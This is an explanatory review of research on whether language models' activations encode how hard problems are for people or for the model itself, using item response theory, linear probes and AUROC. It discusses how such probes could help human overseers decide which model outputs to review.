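# Whether language models internally represent task difficulty, and whether overseers can use it

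## What difficulty means and how it is measured

A language model writes text one word, or piece of a word, at a time, choosing each based on the text so far. While it reads a problem, it computes a very large set of intermediate numbers, called activations. A simple classifier trained on these activations can often predict how hard people find the problem and, less accurately, whether the model will get it wrong. Researchers disagree about why. Models may represent how hard people find a problem, or their own chance of success, or the classifier may detect little more than could be predicted from the problem's wording and the probabilities of its words.

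The dispute matters in practice because an overseer (a person, or another model acting for people) has time to review only a fraction of the proofs, code and reports that models produce. A difficulty signal could help direct that time to the work most likely to contain errors, but only if it tracks the right kind of difficulty, and the word "difficulty" has at least four meanings.

### One problem, four difficulties

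One problem from the February round of the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, a contest for secondary-school students, is to find the largest number of different values that a 16-by-16 grid of whole numbers can contain if no row or column contains more than four different values. The answer is 49.

This task is written in short sentences and common words, so a readability formula, which scores text on such features, would rate it as simple. Surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it, also measures the text rather than the difficulty of the task.

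The problem is hard for people. One value can fill most of the grid, with 48 other values appearing once each, three in every row and column, but a solver has to find that arrangement and then convince themselves that no other is better. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024), a collection of problems with numerical difficulty scores, rates it 0.784 on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes it harder than about 89% of the competition problems in the set.

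A particular language model has its own failure rate on the problem, which need not match 0.784. Suppose a model solves it in 35 of 50 attempts, a failure rate of 0.3. The attempt running now will either reach 49 or not. If it is going to fail, the overseer needs to know that, and a failure rate of 0.3 is not enough to identify which attempts will fail.

A reader can sometimes see that an attempt has failed without knowing how hard the problem is for students, or for the model on average. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) gave a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a contest problem about how many positive numbers can have certain sums. In the ordinary run, the model repeated one fragment of a word over and over and never reached an answer. When the researchers shifted its activations during a run, it correctly answered 64.

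Stronger systems can also fail often on problems they sometimes solve. The research group Epoch AI looked at the four hardest problems on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with four attempts at each. OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, solved each problem at least once but scored only 69% overall, or 11 of 16 attempts. An overseer who accepted every answer because GPT-5 could solve these problems would have accepted five wrong ones.

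### Difficulty for people

The obvious measure of human difficulty is the share of people who get a problem wrong. Its weakness is that it depends on who sat the test: a problem that half of an olympiad squad misses is much harder than one that half of an ordinary class misses. Item response theory (IRT), a set of statistical methods from educational testing, deals with this by estimating the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. In the two-parameter version, which Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied to language models, the probability of a correct answer is

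P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty, both on the same scale. The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 0.5, so b is the ability at which a question goes from usually failed to usually solved. The question's discrimination, a, sets how sharp that change is.

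A student with θ = 1 has a σ(1), or about 0.73, chance of correctly answering a question with b = 0 and a = 1. On a harder question with b = 2 and the same discrimination, the chance is σ(−1), or about 0.27. If both questions had a discrimination of 3, the chances would be about 0.95 and 0.05, and a single answer would provide far more information about the student's ability. θ and b affect the chance of success only through their difference, so the zero point of the scale is a convention.

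Software fits the formula to a table of right and wrong answers, with a row for each test-taker and a column for each question. It looks for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make the table most probable. Unlike raw scores, the resulting abilities stay comparable even when test-takers have answered different questions. The fitted values are also used to calculate person-fit, a measure of how plausible one test-taker's pattern of right and wrong answers is.

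IRT needs many test-takers. If a question happens to split a small group perfectly, with everyone above some ability right and everyone below it wrong, the fit keeps improving as the discrimination parameter *a* increases, so the estimate grows without limit. The difficulty estimate *b* also diverges if everyone passes or everyone fails. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had this problem with up to 192 language models as test-takers. They split the models into random halves, fitted each half separately, and checked whether the 25 questions with the highest estimated discrimination in one half also discriminated well in the other. On one benchmark, those questions kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination. Adding prior assumptions that pull back extreme values raised the figure to 68%.

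The Rasch, or one-parameter, version is simpler because it gives every question the same discrimination. Another variant adds a guessing probability c for multiple-choice questions, so that P(correct) = c + (1 − c)σ(θ − b). With five options and c = 0.2, the student's chance on the harder question rises from 0.27 to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.27, or about 0.42.

### Difficulty for one model

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, according to the probabilities it assigns them, so ten attempts at a problem can give ten different solutions. A problem's difficulty for a single model can therefore be defined as the share of attempts that fail, without a comparison group. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) instead use the share that succeed. They sampled 50 attempts per problem from their smaller models but only 5 from the larger GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI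 model with public weights, because repeated runs of it took too much compute.

A failure rate estimated from five attempts is imprecise. The standard error of a failure rate p over K attempts is √(p(1 − p)/K), which for p = 0.3 is about 0.20 with K = 5 and 0.06 with K = 50. Five attempts also allow only six possible results. A problem that the model fails 30% of the time will produce five successes about one time in six, making it indistinguishable from a problem that the model never fails. *MathArena* (2025), an evaluation project that runs models on new competitions, uses only four attempts per question. The blog post *AI did well on the 2025 AIME* (2025) describes how the project displays them: green for four successes, red for none and yellow for anything between. Yellow therefore covers both problems that a model nearly always solves and problems that it nearly always misses. Noise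 in such labels affects any predictor trained or tested on them, so a low score for the predictor may partly reflect the labels.

The failure rate on a task depends on the model and can change a lot with the model's settings. On the *Easy2Hard-Bench* competition problems, Lugoloobi and colleagues measured accuracies of 60%, 78% and 84% for GPT-OSS-20B at its low, medium and high reasoning levels, which control how much it writes before it answers. The failure rate also depends on how success is counted. If a model solves a problem on 70% of single attempts, it succeeds more than 99% of the time when success means that at least one of five attempts is right (pass@5). When success means that the most common of five answers is right (maj@5), it succeeds about 84% of the time, assuming the wrong attempts all agree with each other.

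Questions that are hard for people can be easy for language models. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) treated 21 models as a class of students and gave them exam questions that human students had already answered. They fitted the Rasch version of IRT to the models' answers and compared the resulting difficulty ranking with the ranking for human students by Spearman correlation, a measure of agreement that runs from −1 to 1. The correlation was 0.13 for US medical licensing questions and 0.39 for mathematics questions from the SAT, the US college admission test. Among the third of the medical questions that students found hardest, 70% were ones that at least nine in ten models answered correctly. Models rarely struggled with questions that were easy for people. On each of the four exams, at most 1.3% of the questions that people found easiest were ones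 that most models failed.

That correlation is low partly because nine in ten models could answer three quarters of all the medical questions, which leaves little variation to rank, and because there were only 21 test-takers. Even so, if an overseer used a list of the questions that people find hard on exams like these, it would send reviewers mostly to answers that the models got right.

### Where the labels come from

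To train a classifier to predict difficulty, researchers need many problems with difficulty labels. Much of the work uses *Easy2Hard-Bench*, which has six sets of problems, three of which matter most here.

| Set | Problems | Whose results | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2H-AMC | 3,975 problems from US school mathematics competitions | Students | IRT with guessing |
| E2H-Codeforces | 7,663 programming problems | Contestants | Glicko-2 |
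| E2H-GSM8K | 1,319 grade-school word problems | Language models | IRT |

Glicko-2 refines the Elo ratings used in chess. Ding and colleagues treat each submission on the programming site Codeforces as a game between the contestant and the problem, so a problem earns a high rating when strong contestants' submissions fail. Unlike IRT as they apply it, Glicko-2 lets a contestant's ability change over time. The remaining datasets contain chess puzzles, labeled using players' results, and science and common-sense questions, labeled using language models' results. All scores are on a scale from 0 to 1.

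The AMC labels are based on students' results in real contests. Ding and colleagues fitted IRT to the percentage of entrants who solved each problem rather than to individual students' answers, and they assumed that entrants at a given contest level are equally able from year to year. They also removed the answer options from the multiple-choice problems, so a model has to produce answers that the students could pick or guess from a list. The guessing term accounts for lucky guesses, but not for how the options help students check their work.

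The GSM8K labels are best read as estimates of human difficulty, although they are computed from language models' results. They describe how a group of models performed, which may be a poor guide to what is difficult for any one model. Ding and colleagues also chose that group to match human judgements, by searching the results of thousands of models on a public leaderboard for the subset whose difficulty ranking came closest. They report that the labels agree with the majority view of human raters on 94% of the pairs they compared, but a good part of that agreement is to be expected from how they chose the models.

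### Building a linear probe

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token position has its own list of numbers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one of the models in these studies, has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers in each list. In models of this kind, the numbers at a position depend only on that token and the tokens before it, so only the numbers at the end of the question can reflect all of it.

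Chat models receive a question inside a template, where a few fixed tokens after the question end the user's turn and open the model's reply. Lugoloobi and colleagues run the model on the question and template, stop before it writes anything, and record the activations at each of these tokens in every layer. They pair each recorded list of activations with the label they want to predict to form one example.

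The probe itself is a weighted sum. It multiplies each activation h by a weight w and adds up the products. For a label on a continuous scale, such as an IRT score or a success rate, the researchers use ridge regression, which picks the weights that minimise

Σ(y − w·h)² + α‖w‖²,

where y is the true label and the sum runs over the training problems. The second term penalises large weights. For a yes-or-no label, such as whether the majority answer was right, they use logistic regression, which passes w·h through the sigmoid to get a probability and carries a similar penalty. The penalty is essential. Their AMC training set has 640 problems, against 3,584 weights for a probe on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and with more weights than examples an unpenalised fit could reproduce the training labels perfectly while learning nothing general.

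Each combination of layer, position and penalty strength α gives one candidate probe, for hundreds in total. The researchers score them all on validation problems not used for fitting, then run only the best one on a separate test set. They need the separate test because the best of several hundred candidates will usually look better on the validation problems than it really is. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, a set of competition problems, the chosen probe scored 0.89 in validation and 0.85 on the test. For GPT-OSS-20B at high reasoning on AIME problems, the score fell from 0.76 to 0.29. But that test had only 30 problems, and the model gets about 96% of AIME problems right, so the 0.29 depends on one or two failures. Lugoloobi and Russell used a simpler procedure, training on four fifths of 500 problems and scoring on the remaining fifth, rotating through all five parts. They reported the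 highest average score at any layer and position. Without a further test set, those figures are likely to be slightly too high.

A linear probe predicts difficulty from a weighted sum of the activations. A more flexible classifier might compute difficulty from other information in the activations, so its success would be weaker evidence that the model itself represents difficulty. A linear probe is less able to do this, but it can still succeed by detecting any property that correlates with difficulty in the training problems. A high score also does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects.

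### Scoring the predictions

Suppose a probe predicts a model's failure rate on five problems, and the model then makes one attempt at each.

| Problem | True failure rate | Probe's prediction | Outcome of the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.15 | right |
| B | 0.2 | 0.30 | right |
| C | 0.4 | 0.25 | wrong |
| D | 0.6 | 0.70 | right |
| E | 0.9 | 0.80 | wrong |

Spearman correlation compares the order of the predictions with the order of the true rates. The probe swaps B and C but ranks the other problems correctly. With n problems and no ties, the formula is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a problem's two ranks. Here d is 1 for B and C and 0 for the others, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9.

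AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, suits yes-or-no outcomes. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table has two failures and three successes, making six pairs. E scores higher than all three successes and C scores higher than only A, so four of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.67. Using the true failure rates as scores would put only five pairs in the right order, because the attempt at D happened to succeed. Chance in single attempts therefore limits the AUROC that any predictor of failure rates can reach. When the attempts come from many different tasks, as they do here, a high AUROC may also reflect only which tasks are hard. Within-task AUROC avoids this by comparing attempts at the same task.

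Both measures depend only on the order of the predictions. Halving every prediction in the table would change neither score, even though the probe would then give E a 40% chance of failure when the true chance is 90%. Predictions are calibrated when the stated probabilities match how often the outcomes happen, so about 30% of all the cases given a 30% chance of failure do fail. An overseer who can review a hundred outputs a day and wants the riskiest hundred needs only a good ranking. Calibration is necessary if the overseer instead reviews every output with more than a 5% chance of being wrong, or weighs that chance against the effort of a check.

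A common fix is Platt scaling, which Lugoloobi and colleagues apply to their yes-or-no probes. It uses validation data to fit a sigmoid curve that converts raw scores into probabilities, normally without changing their order. The curve reflects how common failures were in that data, so the probabilities can be misleading on a different mix of tasks. AUROC does not reflect how common failures are. For example, a probe with an AUROC of about 0.8 might have a threshold that catches 70% of failures but also flags 25% of successes. If 10 outputs in 1,000 are wrong, the overseer receives 7 of them, along with about 250 that are fine.

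## The view that models represent what people find hard

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, and much of it contains clues about how hard problems are. Textbooks put easier exercises first, contest archives list problems in order of difficulty, and students on forums ask for help with problems they can't solve. A model that has learned from enough of this text could represent how hard people find a problem even if it can't solve the problem. A probe for human difficulty would then succeed because the activations already contain this information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

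### Probes on sixty models

The main evidence for this view is an October 2025 study by Lugoloobi and Russell. They trained probes on 60 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). These included chat models, models specialised in mathematics or code, and base models, which have learned only to continue text. They drew 500 problems at random from each of three *Easy2Hard-Bench* sets and reported each model's best score in five-fold cross-validation (training on 400 problems and testing on the other 100, in rotation).

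The best Spearman correlations were 0.88 for the AMC contest problems, 0.81 for the Codeforces programming problems and 0.58 for the GSM8K word problems. If predictions and labels both roughly follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.88 means that the probe picks the harder of two random problems about 85% of the time. A correlation of 0.58 corresponds to about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

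Only the GSM8K labels come from language models' results, so Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models encode difficulty for people well, but encode difficulty for other language models much less well.

They also fitted a power law to see how probe quality changes with model size:

1 − ρ = C · N^(−α)

ρ is a model's best Spearman correlation, so the left side is the gap between its probe's ranking and a perfect one. N is the number of parameters, and C and α are fitted constants. The gap closes faster with model size when α is larger.

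| Set | Whose results | Lowest and highest score | α | Gap closed by ten times the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | Students | 0.82 to 0.88 | 0.045 | 10% |
| Codeforces | Contestants | 0.52 to 0.81 | 0.066 | 14% |
| GSM8K | Language models | 0.37 to 0.58 | 0.020 | 5% |

These effects are small. Taken literally, the AMC exponent implies that halving the remaining gap would take about five million times as many parameters. By R-squared, the law accounts for only 40% of the variation between models on AMC and 12% on GSM8K, so most of the variation comes from something other than size. The kind of training may explain some of it. Llama-3.1-70B scores 0.65 on Codeforces as a base model and 0.81 after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests without changing its size.

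### Small models score almost as well

Model size has only a weak effect on the scores, which supports this view. The lowest AMC score of any model is 0.82, from a coding model with 0.5 billion parameters. The base version of that model scores 0.839, slightly above the 0.833 of a 32-billion-parameter model in the same family. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the model that repeated a word fragment instead of answering a contest problem, also scores 0.82. Models this small fail on most of the harder contest problems, so the signal does not seem to depend on being able to solve them. Similarly, a person who has never solved an olympiad problem can usually tell one from a school exercise.

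But small models may do well because the task is easier than it looks. The AMC set mixes several contests, from one for younger students up to the Harvard-MIT tournament, and a probe that could only recognise the contest would get much of the ranking right. Models may also have seen the problems before. In *DeepMath-103K*, He, Liang and colleagues (2025) found 90% of the problems from two contest-based tests, AMC23 and AIME24, in the public mathematics data they gathered to build a training set. Copies of these problems often come with the contest's name and the problem's number, and problems later in a contest tend to be harder. Scoring the probes separately within each contest would help to show how much of the 0.88 comes from this kind of recognition.

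Models do much worse when researchers ask them directly. Li and colleagues gave 21 models exam questions with the correct answers and asked them to rate the difficulty for students. The Spearman correlation between the ratings and students' results averaged 0.28 overall and 0.41 on SAT mathematics. Newer models were not reliably better. On SAT mathematics, GPT-5 reached 0.25, compared with 0.40 for the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo.

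Lugoloobi and Russell think that models hold information about human difficulty that they cannot put into words. The contrast fits that idea, but the two results are not directly comparable. The SAT questions are different problems, with only three difficulty levels, and Li and colleagues' models had no rated examples to learn from, while each probe had 400. Some of the probe's advantage may therefore come from learning what students' results look like, which a model prompted without examples cannot do.

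### The problems differ as well as the labels

Comparing AMC with GSM8K cannot isolate human difficulty from model difficulty, because the two sets contain different problems as well as labels from different sources.

The AMC set ranges from a question about two people frosting cupcakes, which Ding and colleagues rate at 0.134, to questions they rate harder than the 16-by-16 grid, which is at 0.784. GSM8K contains only grade-school word problems. A narrower range of difficulty lowers the correlation even if the probe is equally good, because errors in the labels are then larger relative to the real differences between problems. If the true difficulties in a set have a standard deviation three times that of the label errors, a perfect probe would correlate with the labels at 3/√(3² + 1), or about 0.95. If the problems are so alike in difficulty that the two standard deviations are equal, the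 limit falls to 1/√2, or about 0.71.

The GSM8K labels are also a poor measure of how hard problems are for models, since they have 94% agreement with human raters. A probe that scores badly on GSM8K may simply be bad at ranking easy arithmetic problems by how hard people find them.

Lugoloobi and Russell's results for Codeforces support this suspicion. If the scores depended mainly on the source of the labels, Codeforces scores should resemble AMC scores, since both sets use people's results. They do for the largest instruction-tuned Llama model, but for most of the 56 models with scores on all three sets, the Codeforces score is closer to the GSM8K score. One 1.7-billion-parameter base model scores 0.83 on AMC, 0.52 on Codeforces and 0.46 on GSM8K. Its score drops by 0.31 between the two human-labelled sets, but by only 0.06 between Codeforces and GSM8K, which has model labels.

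In a later study, Lugoloobi and colleagues tested probes for both kinds of difficulty on the same AMC problems. The probes scored 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success rate.

None of this undermines the AMC result itself. A linear probe can rank contest problems by how students did on them, with a correlation above 0.8 in every model that Lugoloobi and Russell tried. But the GSM8K comparison cannot show, as it was meant to, that the signal reflects difficulty for people in particular.

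### One model through reinforcement learning

Lugoloobi and Russell also tracked the probes while training a model with reinforcement learning. In their method, the model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the attempts that did better than the group's average more likely. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 8,890 problems from the three hardest of the MATH set's five levels and saved a copy of the model at every step. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2% at step 43 of 67.

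Lugoloobi and Russell trained new probes on each saved copy of the model, so a drop in score could not be the result of using an outdated probe. The AMC probes' scores held steady or improved, especially in the middle layers. The GSM8K probes' scores fell across the early and middle layers, in places by up to half. They interpret these results to mean that reinforcement learning strengthens a stable signal of difficulty for humans while overwriting a noisy signal of difficulty for the model.

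They then subtracted a straight-line trend over training steps from both probe quality and accuracy, and checked whether what was left moved together. Steps with unusually good AMC probes had unusually high accuracy (a slope of +6.66, p < 0.001), while for GSM8K the relationship was reversed (−0.63, p = 0.022). Those p-values are probably too small, because copies of the model from neighbouring steps are nearly identical and so are not independent observations. Also, if accuracy climbs and then levels off, subtracting a straight line leaves a curve, and any other quantity with a similar curve will appear related to it.

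These results come from one training run of one small model. They show that the two probe scores can move in opposite directions during training, and because the researchers took measurements at every step, the split is unlikely to be an accident of which copies of the model they examined. But one run is not enough to establish that the split would recur with a different random seed, let alone in a larger model. Lugoloobi and Russell acknowledge that they lacked the computer memory to track several seeds.

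The earlier flaw also applies here. The training problems were contest mathematics without the easy levels, and MATH shares a few problems with the AMC set. Training on them might improve a model's representation of contest problems but not of grade-school arithmetic, regardless of who supplied the labels. Repeating the run with both kinds of label on the same problems would settle whether the source of the labels makes a difference.

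### Labels that a model supplied

Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, tested the idea on a different set of labels. They trained linear probes on the last token of problems from DeepMath, a training set by He and colleagues with difficulty levels from 3 to 9. The probes ranked unseen DeepMath problems well, with Spearman correlations of 0.85 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 0.87 for a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and 0.82 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

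GPT-4o produced the DeepMath difficulty labels, although Lee and colleagues describe them as human annotations. For each problem, He and colleagues gave GPT-4o the difficulty guidelines of Art of Problem Solving, a website for contest mathematics, and averaged six of its ratings. The labels are therefore one model's estimate of how hard people find the problems, and such estimates are imperfect. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate SAT mathematics questions, its ratings had a correlation of 0.55 with students' results. Other models also fail more often on problems at the higher DeepMath levels, so high scores on this set could reflect difficulty for people or for models.

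The probes generalised somewhat. When Lee and colleagues applied them to GSM8K without further training, the predictions fell at the low end of the scale, as expected for easier problems. This is weak evidence, since the test had no difficulty labels for GSM8K and a probe could separate grade-school word problems from advanced mathematics by topic. MATH500 is a better test because its problems are labelled with five difficulty levels. The average predicted difficulty rose with each level for all three models, from 2.3 to 4.6 for Qwen. The correlations for individual problems were much lower than on DeepMath: 0.47 for Qwen, 0.41 for Llama and 0.25 for the DeepSeek-trained model. They were about as high within single subjects such as algebra, so the predictions on MATH500 did not depend only on subject.

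In a revised version, Lee and colleagues added a check that gave the view less support. They calculated how much of the correlation with the DeepMath labels remained after accounting for topic, question length and entropy, which here measures how unsure the model is about the first word of its reply. The correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.43 for the DeepSeek-trained model, from 0.82 to 0.29 for Llama, and from 0.85 to 0.10 for Qwen. Yet Qwen's probe, which kept the least correlation, transferred best to MATH500. With only three models this may be chance, but it could also be that the probes transfer to new problems largely because they pick up topic, length and uncertainty.

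Lee and colleagues also cut off Qwen's solutions at various points and applied the probe there. The predicted difficulty barely changed until the solution was complete, then dropped sharply. How hard students find a problem does not change when a model finishes solving it, so a signal of human difficulty alone should not have dropped. The probe may partly track how much work remains, or it may just be unreliable at the end of an answer because it was trained on the ends of questions.

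### The same problems in 21 languages

A probe trained on English problems might depend on particular English words. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*. They used GPT-5.1 to translate the roughly 4,000 AMC problems into 20 other languages, including Italian, Japanese, Telugu and Swahili. They trained each probe on about 3,000 problems in one language and tested it on the remaining 1,000 in all 21 languages. The test problems were the same in every language, so no probe had seen a translation of one in training.

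In four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, average correlations were 0.80 to 0.85 when the training and test languages matched and 0.76 to 0.78 when they did not. These averages may be slightly high because the researchers chose the best layer and penalty strength on the test problems, but the drop from changing language is still small. A probe trained on Telugu problems could not have relied on vocabulary to rank Italian ones.

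In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, probes did best at about layer 30 within one language and at about layer 16 across languages. When probes from the layer that was best for their own language ranked problems in other languages, their correlation was on average 0.177 lower than at the best layer for each pair of languages. At the layer that was best for transfer, the correlation within the same language was only 0.014 below its peak. Civelli and colleagues infer that models first form an estimate of difficulty common to all languages and later adapt it to the language of the text.

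The first half of that account has better support than the second. An advantage of 0.014 is weak evidence for a separate, language-specific stage. The depth at which it appears also varies. In Qwen3-8B, probes within one language peaked at about layer 14 of 36. A simpler reading is that a usable signal is present by the middle of the network or earlier, and that later layers mix it with details of the language, which makes it harder for one probe to work across all languages.

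Translating a contest problem from English into Swahili also leaves its numbers, equations and geometric symbols mostly unchanged, along with its topic and approximate length. Civelli and colleagues take their results as evidence against an explanation based on surface features of language. The results rule out English vocabulary as the explanation, but a probe that responds to dense notation would transfer just as well. Separating such cues from difficulty requires baselines that use only the text.

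The signal is also similar in different models. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) trained a probe on each of four models to predict how long one of those models would reason about each of 497 olympiad-style problems. The probes ranked the problems almost identically, with a correlation of at least 0.926 between any two. Some agreement was inevitable, because all four probes learned from the same labels. But each probe's correlation with those labels was only 0.77 to 0.79, so the probes seem to share their mistakes too. They are probably responding to the same properties of the problems. Simple features of the text explained about half of the variance in their predictions.

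## The view that models represent their own chance of success

If a model's activations carry an estimate of its own chance of success, that estimate has to come from something other than textbooks or contest archives, which don't record how often a particular model will fail. One possible source is how familiar the subject of a question is. The estimate would be more useful to an overseer than an estimate of human difficulty, since models answer many questions that people find hard. But it is hard to show that the signal tracks the particular model's chance of success, and not just whether almost any model would get the question wrong.

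### From asking the model to reading its activations

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tried two ways of getting Anthropic models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters to assess themselves. In one, the model proposed an answer and then judged whether it was true. In the other, the researchers trained the model to predict, from the question alone, what share of its answers would be right. They called this prediction P(IK), for "I know".

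P(IK) partly carried over to new tasks. When models learned to predict it from trivia alone, their predictions helped to separate the arithmetic, story-completion and coding questions they could answer from those they couldn't, although the probabilities were poorly calibrated on these tasks. P(IK) also rose when the researchers supplied a relevant document with a trivia question or a useful hint with a word problem.

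The main objection, which Kadavath and colleagues note in a footnote, is that the model may have learned how hard a question is in general rather than its own chance of answering it correctly. They tested this with two models of about equal ability trained on different text. Each model predicted its own successes only somewhat better than the other's, so much of the signal was probably common to both.

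Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, left the language model unchanged and trained a small neural network as a separate classifier. It used the model's activations as the model read or wrote a statement to estimate the probability that the statement was true. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they trained the classifier on five topics and tested it on a sixth, so that it could not succeed by learning facts about one topic.

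That method assesses a finished statement. Later researchers took the measurement after the model had processed the question but before it had written any of its answer. Many also replaced the neural network with a linear probe.

### A direction for correctness on factual questions

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, looked for what they call an in-advance correctness direction in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations at the last token of a question, let it answer, and sorted the activations by whether the answer was right. The direction is the difference between the two averages:

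w = μ(right) − μ(wrong).

To score a new question, they take its activations h, subtract the midpoint μ between the two averages, and measure how far the result lies along w:

score = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖.

A high score means the question falls on the same side as those the model got right. The method has no weights to tune, though the layer must be chosen, and it needs little data. About 160 trivia questions gave a usable direction, and 2,560 did as well as the full set of more than 48,000.

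They fitted the direction on trivia questions and tested it on other sets without refitting. They compared it with the confidence the model gave when prompted and with a classifier whose only input was a numerical summary of the question's text, produced by an unrelated OpenAI model. The table shows the lowest and highest AUROC across the six models.

| Test questions | Direction | Stated confidence | Text-only classifier |
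|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (the training set) | 0.73 to 0.83 | 0.50 to 0.64 | 0.76 to 0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68 to 0.83 | 0.50 to 0.64 | 0.58 to 0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73 to 0.88 | 0.50 to 0.76 | 0.66 to 0.71 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78 to 0.86 | 0.50 to 0.91 | 0.34 to 0.53 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59 to 0.77 | 0.50 to 0.67 | 0.57 to 0.64 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.56 to 0.60 |

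On trivia, the text-only classifier beat the direction for five of the six models. On the four sets in the middle of the table, the direction came first in 22 of 24 comparisons. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the activations hold a signal about the model's competence that the question's text does not. But the researchers also fitted the two predictors differently, and a plain difference of averages may transfer better than a fitted classifier, whatever the input.

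Several models sometimes replied that they didn't know, although the prompt urged them to answer. Those questions scored low on the direction, below the ones the models tried and got wrong. Among the birth years that one Mistral model got right, Charles Darwin's and Albert Einstein's scored highest. This is equally consistent with the direction measuring the model's confidence or the person's fame. A famous person's birth year appears often in any model's training text, so a direction that tracked fame would predict success for all six models without measuring anything specific to one of them.

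Directions fitted on the smaller question sets were mostly at right angles to one another, except for those from cities and notable people. Some probably reflect cues specific to one set of questions. The trivia direction transferred best, most likely because its questions are varied.

The trivia direction was close to chance at predicting which grade-school word problems the models would solve. The models probably answered without writing out the steps, which may explain the result. They solved only 11% to 44% of the GSM8K problems, while Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model, solved 69% on single attempts in the later study by Lugoloobi and colleagues. There is no obvious reason a signal for remembering facts would predict success at arithmetic done without written steps.

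Probes do better on mathematics when they are trained on it. In the same later study, probes trained on GSM8K predicted success on unseen GSM8K problems with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.77. For three Qwen models that write fairly short solutions, GSM8K probes also scored 0.76 to 0.80 on the harder MATH problems. For reasoning models, which write at length before they answer, GSM8K probes scored only 0.54 to 0.66 on MATH. The evidence therefore favours several signals, each useful for a family of related tasks, over a single estimate of success for all tasks.

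### Two kinds of difficulty on the same problems

The comparison on AMC problems comes closer to separating difficulty for the model from difficulty for people, because Lugoloobi and colleagues had both labels for every problem. Their probes reached a Spearman correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success rate. Yet at every reasoning level, the probe for the model's success predicted which problems GPT-OSS-20B would get wrong by majority vote over five attempts better than the students' actual difficulty scores did, not just better than a probe's estimate of those scores.

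These results are compatible because the two correlations are with different targets. If human difficulty had a correlation of only 0.35 with a model's failure rate, then a probe that recovered human difficulty perfectly would also correlate with that failure rate at 0.35. A probe that recovered human difficulty at 0.83 would correlate with the failure rate at about 0.83 × 0.35, or 0.29, if its errors were unrelated to the model's failures. A probe that recovered the model's own failure rate at 0.40 would therefore predict its failures better than either.

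Label noise also accounts for some of the gap between 0.83 and 0.40, since the success rates for GPT-OSS-20B come from only five attempts per problem.

Lugoloobi and colleagues describe the result as a model-specific notion of difficulty inside the model. The data partly support this: the activations contain information about the model's failures that students' results do not, and the probes did better than baselines built from word frequencies and question length. But a probe trained on a model's failures can use any pattern in them. If the model were weak at geometry, a probe that detected geometry problems would predict its failures better than students' results do, even if the model represented nothing about itself. A stricter test would repeat the cross-comparison by Kadavath and colleagues and check whether a model's activations predict its own failures better than another model's activations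 do.

### Longer reasoning in GPT-OSS-20B

Lugoloobi and colleagues report that as they raised the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B from low to high, its accuracy on mathematics rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the AUROC of the linear probe fell from 0.78 to 0.64. They conclude that extended reasoning makes the signal harder to read. If models did represent their own chance of success, one might expect a stronger reasoner to do it better.

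The headline accuracy is for MATH alone, and the headline AUROC is an average over three problem sets. The results for each set and for AMC are more mixed.

| Test set | Accuracy, low to high effort | Linear probe, AUROC | Non-linear probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 86.6% to 92.0% | 0.848 to 0.855 | 0.831 to 0.823 |
| GSM8K | 90.0% to 94.4% | 0.767 to 0.680 | 0.763 to 0.610 |
| AIME 2025 | 40.0% to 93.3% | 0.731 to 0.375 | 0.769 to 0.858 |
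| AMC (not in the average) | 60.3% to 83.7% | 0.793 to 0.691 | unclear |

The linear probe did not get worse on MATH. Most of the fall in the average comes from AIME 2025, a contest with 30 problems. At high effort the model solved 28 of them and failed two, which gives 56 pairs of one failure and one success. The probe ordered 21 of those pairs correctly. The most extreme result in the table therefore depends on just two failed problems. Without AIME, the average falls only from 0.81 to 0.77.

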